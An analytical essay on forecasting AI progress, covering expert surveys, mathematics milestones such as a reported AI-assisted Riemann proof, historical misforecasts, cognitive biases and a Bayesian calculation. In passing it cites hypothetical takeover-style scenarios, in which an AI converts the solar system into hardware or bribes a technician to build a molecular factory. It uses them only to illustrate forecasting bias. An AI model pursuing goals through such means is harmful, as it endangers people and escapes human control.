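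Researchers' forecasts varied with the wording of the same question. In 2023, those asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to give the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that people who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to work in the field, and so to receive such surveys.

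Forecasters had already underestimated AI at school competitions. Around the end of 2021, Christiano gave a probability of less than 8% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Several systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had given the result only about twice the probability Christiano had, so it's weak evidence that he is the better forecaster.

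In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. On climate technology, however, the participants were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be considerably cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they did.

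The institute's later panel did only somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter said less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the paper came out. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030, but Astra scored higher than that on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from the end of 2025, again found that benchmark results had outpaced most near-term forecasts, this time on hard programming problems.

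Murphy and colleagues also asked about a physical technology, and the median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. We can't score that forecast yet, so almost all the forecasts we can use to judge the panel are about work that AI can do on a computer.

Some amateurs were closer on mathematics. In July 2025, traders in a play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. That November, users of Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem to fall, in a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

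Hardly anyone foresaw the timing of the Riemann proof. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of the forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. As late as July 2026, Metaculus users expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Tao said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window that turned out to include it.

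A few people predicted the proof correctly. Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting in December 2024 that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. A social media user called Myk named 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the proof. But the post was fiction, and in it AI went on to overturn Gödel's theorems the following February. Among many thousands of posts about the future of AI, one is likely to name the right date by luck.

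People have sometimes overestimated machines at mathematics, too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write Logic Theorist, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. Simon's optimism came from one early success, and much of the excitement of 2026 also came from a single early success.

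### What complexity theorists believed

Specialists have also misjudged their own subject. The autumn's results concern four conjectures that AI systems have now proved or reportedly refuted.

| Conjecture | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Proved |
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved, according to Lean |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is true | Refuted, if the algorithms withstand review |
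| Matrix multiplication has exponent 2 | Refuted, if OpenAI's proof of 9/4 is right |

Many theorists used the third as a working assumption, although Williams doubted it. Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in the fourth, and says he was sceptical because he knew of no strong argument either way. Four cases are too few for a success rate, and they aren't a fair sample because they are the ones that AI could settle. But they show that agreement among experts isn't enough when the only evidence is that nobody has found a better algorithm.

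Theorists have also judged difficulty poorly. Aaronson had never expected a proof that the matrix exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. OpenAI now claims to have proved the first, while the second remains open. If a leading expert can't reliably rank two problems in his own field, a forecaster is unlikely to judge by intuition whether proving a theorem is harder than building a molecular factory.

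Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the apparent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. His odds went from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1, so he treated the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP, and the later proof as about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP. These are small adjustments for two of the biggest results in the field's history, and P versus NP is far closer to those results than any engineering question is.

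### Errors about physical technology

With machines, people have often been too hopeful.

In 2016 several large car companies promised cars that could drive themselves without supervision in most conditions by 2021. Allyn-Feuer predicted at the time that they would fail because of the many unusual situations that arise on the road. He was right about cars for ordinary buyers, although Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in part of the Phoenix area by late 2020. Tesla had no robotaxis on the road that year, although Elon Musk had said in 2019 that it would have more than a million.

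In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a UN conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the target (3.15 megajoules against 2.05). The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station yet sells electricity from fusion. The Nanofactory Collaboration apparently fell far short of its goals for 2023.

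Sceptics have been just as wrong. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Even Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942.

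Rutherford had a good reason for doubt, since physicists were splitting atoms by firing particles at them, and accelerating the particles took far more energy than the atoms released. He hadn't thought of a reaction that keeps itself going, an idea Leo Szilard had soon after reading a report of Rutherford's speech. But nobody knew which element would work until an experiment in late 1938 unexpectedly revealed that uranium atoms can split in two. Building the first reactor then took four years and hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite.

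This case suggests that a superb reasoner could find a missing idea like Szilard's at once, which would have removed Rutherford's objection. Finding out about uranium would have been harder, although physicists had been bombarding it with neutrons since 1934 and a better reasoner might have recognised what they were seeing. The optimists, by contrast, failed mainly because developers of cars and fusion reactors kept discovering problems by running the machines. More intelligence would have helped only as far as it could predict those problems.

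All these cases are famous because the forecasts were very wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail or which direction of error is more common.

### Where the errors come from

Many of the errors come from judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. Any town has people who can wire a house, while the best mathematicians failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so it seemed natural to expect that AI would wire a house first.

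Alexandr Wang of Meta still judges feats by their intellectual difficulty. In Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he calls the Riemann proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment, beyond even the atomic bomb, and infers that AI has surpassed the difficulty of nearly every major field. He accepts that other fields need know-how and context, but says that raw intelligence was not the bottleneck there. That weakens his inference, because more intelligence may not speed up those fields much. Around nine tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget, for example, went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium.

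Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, told BNT's *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката* that mathematics is easy for AI because people can tell the computer exactly what the goal is. His explanation suggests a better way to judge which feats are within reach, based on how precisely people can specify the goal. By that standard, AI should be able to prove a theorem well before it can wire an old house, though the standard doesn't cover the time and materials that physical work needs.

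Vivid stories are another source of error. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Bostrom meant to illustrate how a goal can have terrible side effects, not to make a forecast. The AI that helped settle the hypothesis used ordinary data centres, but readers of the story could easily assume that an AI able to settle it could also dismantle planets. According to the article, AI might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

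Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. Detail also adds to the persuasiveness of a scenario in which an AI orders proteins, bribes a technician and grows a factory in a beaker. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%.

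But that scenario may be one of many. If there were ten independent routes to a molecular factory, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65%. Real routes are seldom independent, since the same shortage of experimental data could block all ten. Forecasters tend to forget whichever consideration weakens the conclusion they prefer, whether that is the steps a route requires or the existence of other routes.

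People also anchor on one impressive feat. In the week after the Riemann announcement, traders on real-money markets raised the probability that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, a more than 19-fold increase in the odds. They also gave a 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days. Mowshowitz thinks the original 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction. He also thinks people who had expected a Riemann proof in 2026 had little reason to update when it came. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, reacted more moderately to the results of late November. According to Inc. Russia, he raised his probability of artificial general intelligence by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9.

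Yudkowsky argues for a larger update because, he says, the Riemann hypothesis was the one result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. In his view, this rules out the suspicion that AI had solved only problems that happened to be easy. Naming the problem in advance does make the proof stronger evidence about mathematics, but it does less to connect mathematics with engineering, because people chose the problem using the same human sense of what is hard. Yudkowsky also expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Engineers can definitely test a new battery, but each test takes months.

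### How far a proof should move a forecast

General reasoning helps an AI with both a proof and a machine. Training on millions of automatically checked proofs may help only with mathematics, while laboratories, materials and test data help only with the machine. A calculation can account for these factors separately.

Take the question of whether a particular AI will get a working molecular factory built within ten years. All the numbers here are illustrative.

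| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the AI has strong general reasoning | 20% |
| Chance that it settles P versus NP, if it has | 90% |
| Chance that it settles P versus NP through specialised training, if it hasn't | 30% |
| Chance of the factory, if it has strong general reasoning | 30% |
| Chance of the factory, if it hasn't | 2% |

The fourth figure is only 30% because even a superb reasoner may not get the experiments and parts it needs in time.

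Before the proof, the chance of the factory is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%.

Now the AI settles P versus NP. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has strong general reasoning rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

The chance of the factory becomes 0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 2%, or about 14%. This is nearly double the chance before the proof, but the factory remains unlikely. The estimate assumes that the proof affects the factory's chances only as evidence of general reasoning.

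No number of proofs could raise the chance of the factory above 30%, because the AI would still need the laboratory. A second proof would add very little. Suppose an AI that has produced one proof has a 95% chance of producing another if it has strong general reasoning, and an 80% chance if it has only specialised training. The second proof then raises the chance of the factory from 14% to about 15%. A forecaster who wrongly treated the two proofs as independent evidence would put it at 21%.

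Other news would change the chance of the factory more. If the AI's developer opened a large automated laboratory after the first proof, and this raised the fourth figure from 30% to 70%, that chance would go from 14% to 31%.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, and people disagree about them. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view might think that specialised training has only a 3% chance of settling P versus NP, and that a strong general reasoner has a 90% chance of getting the factory built. With those two changes, the same proof raises the chance that the factory gets built from 20% to 80%.
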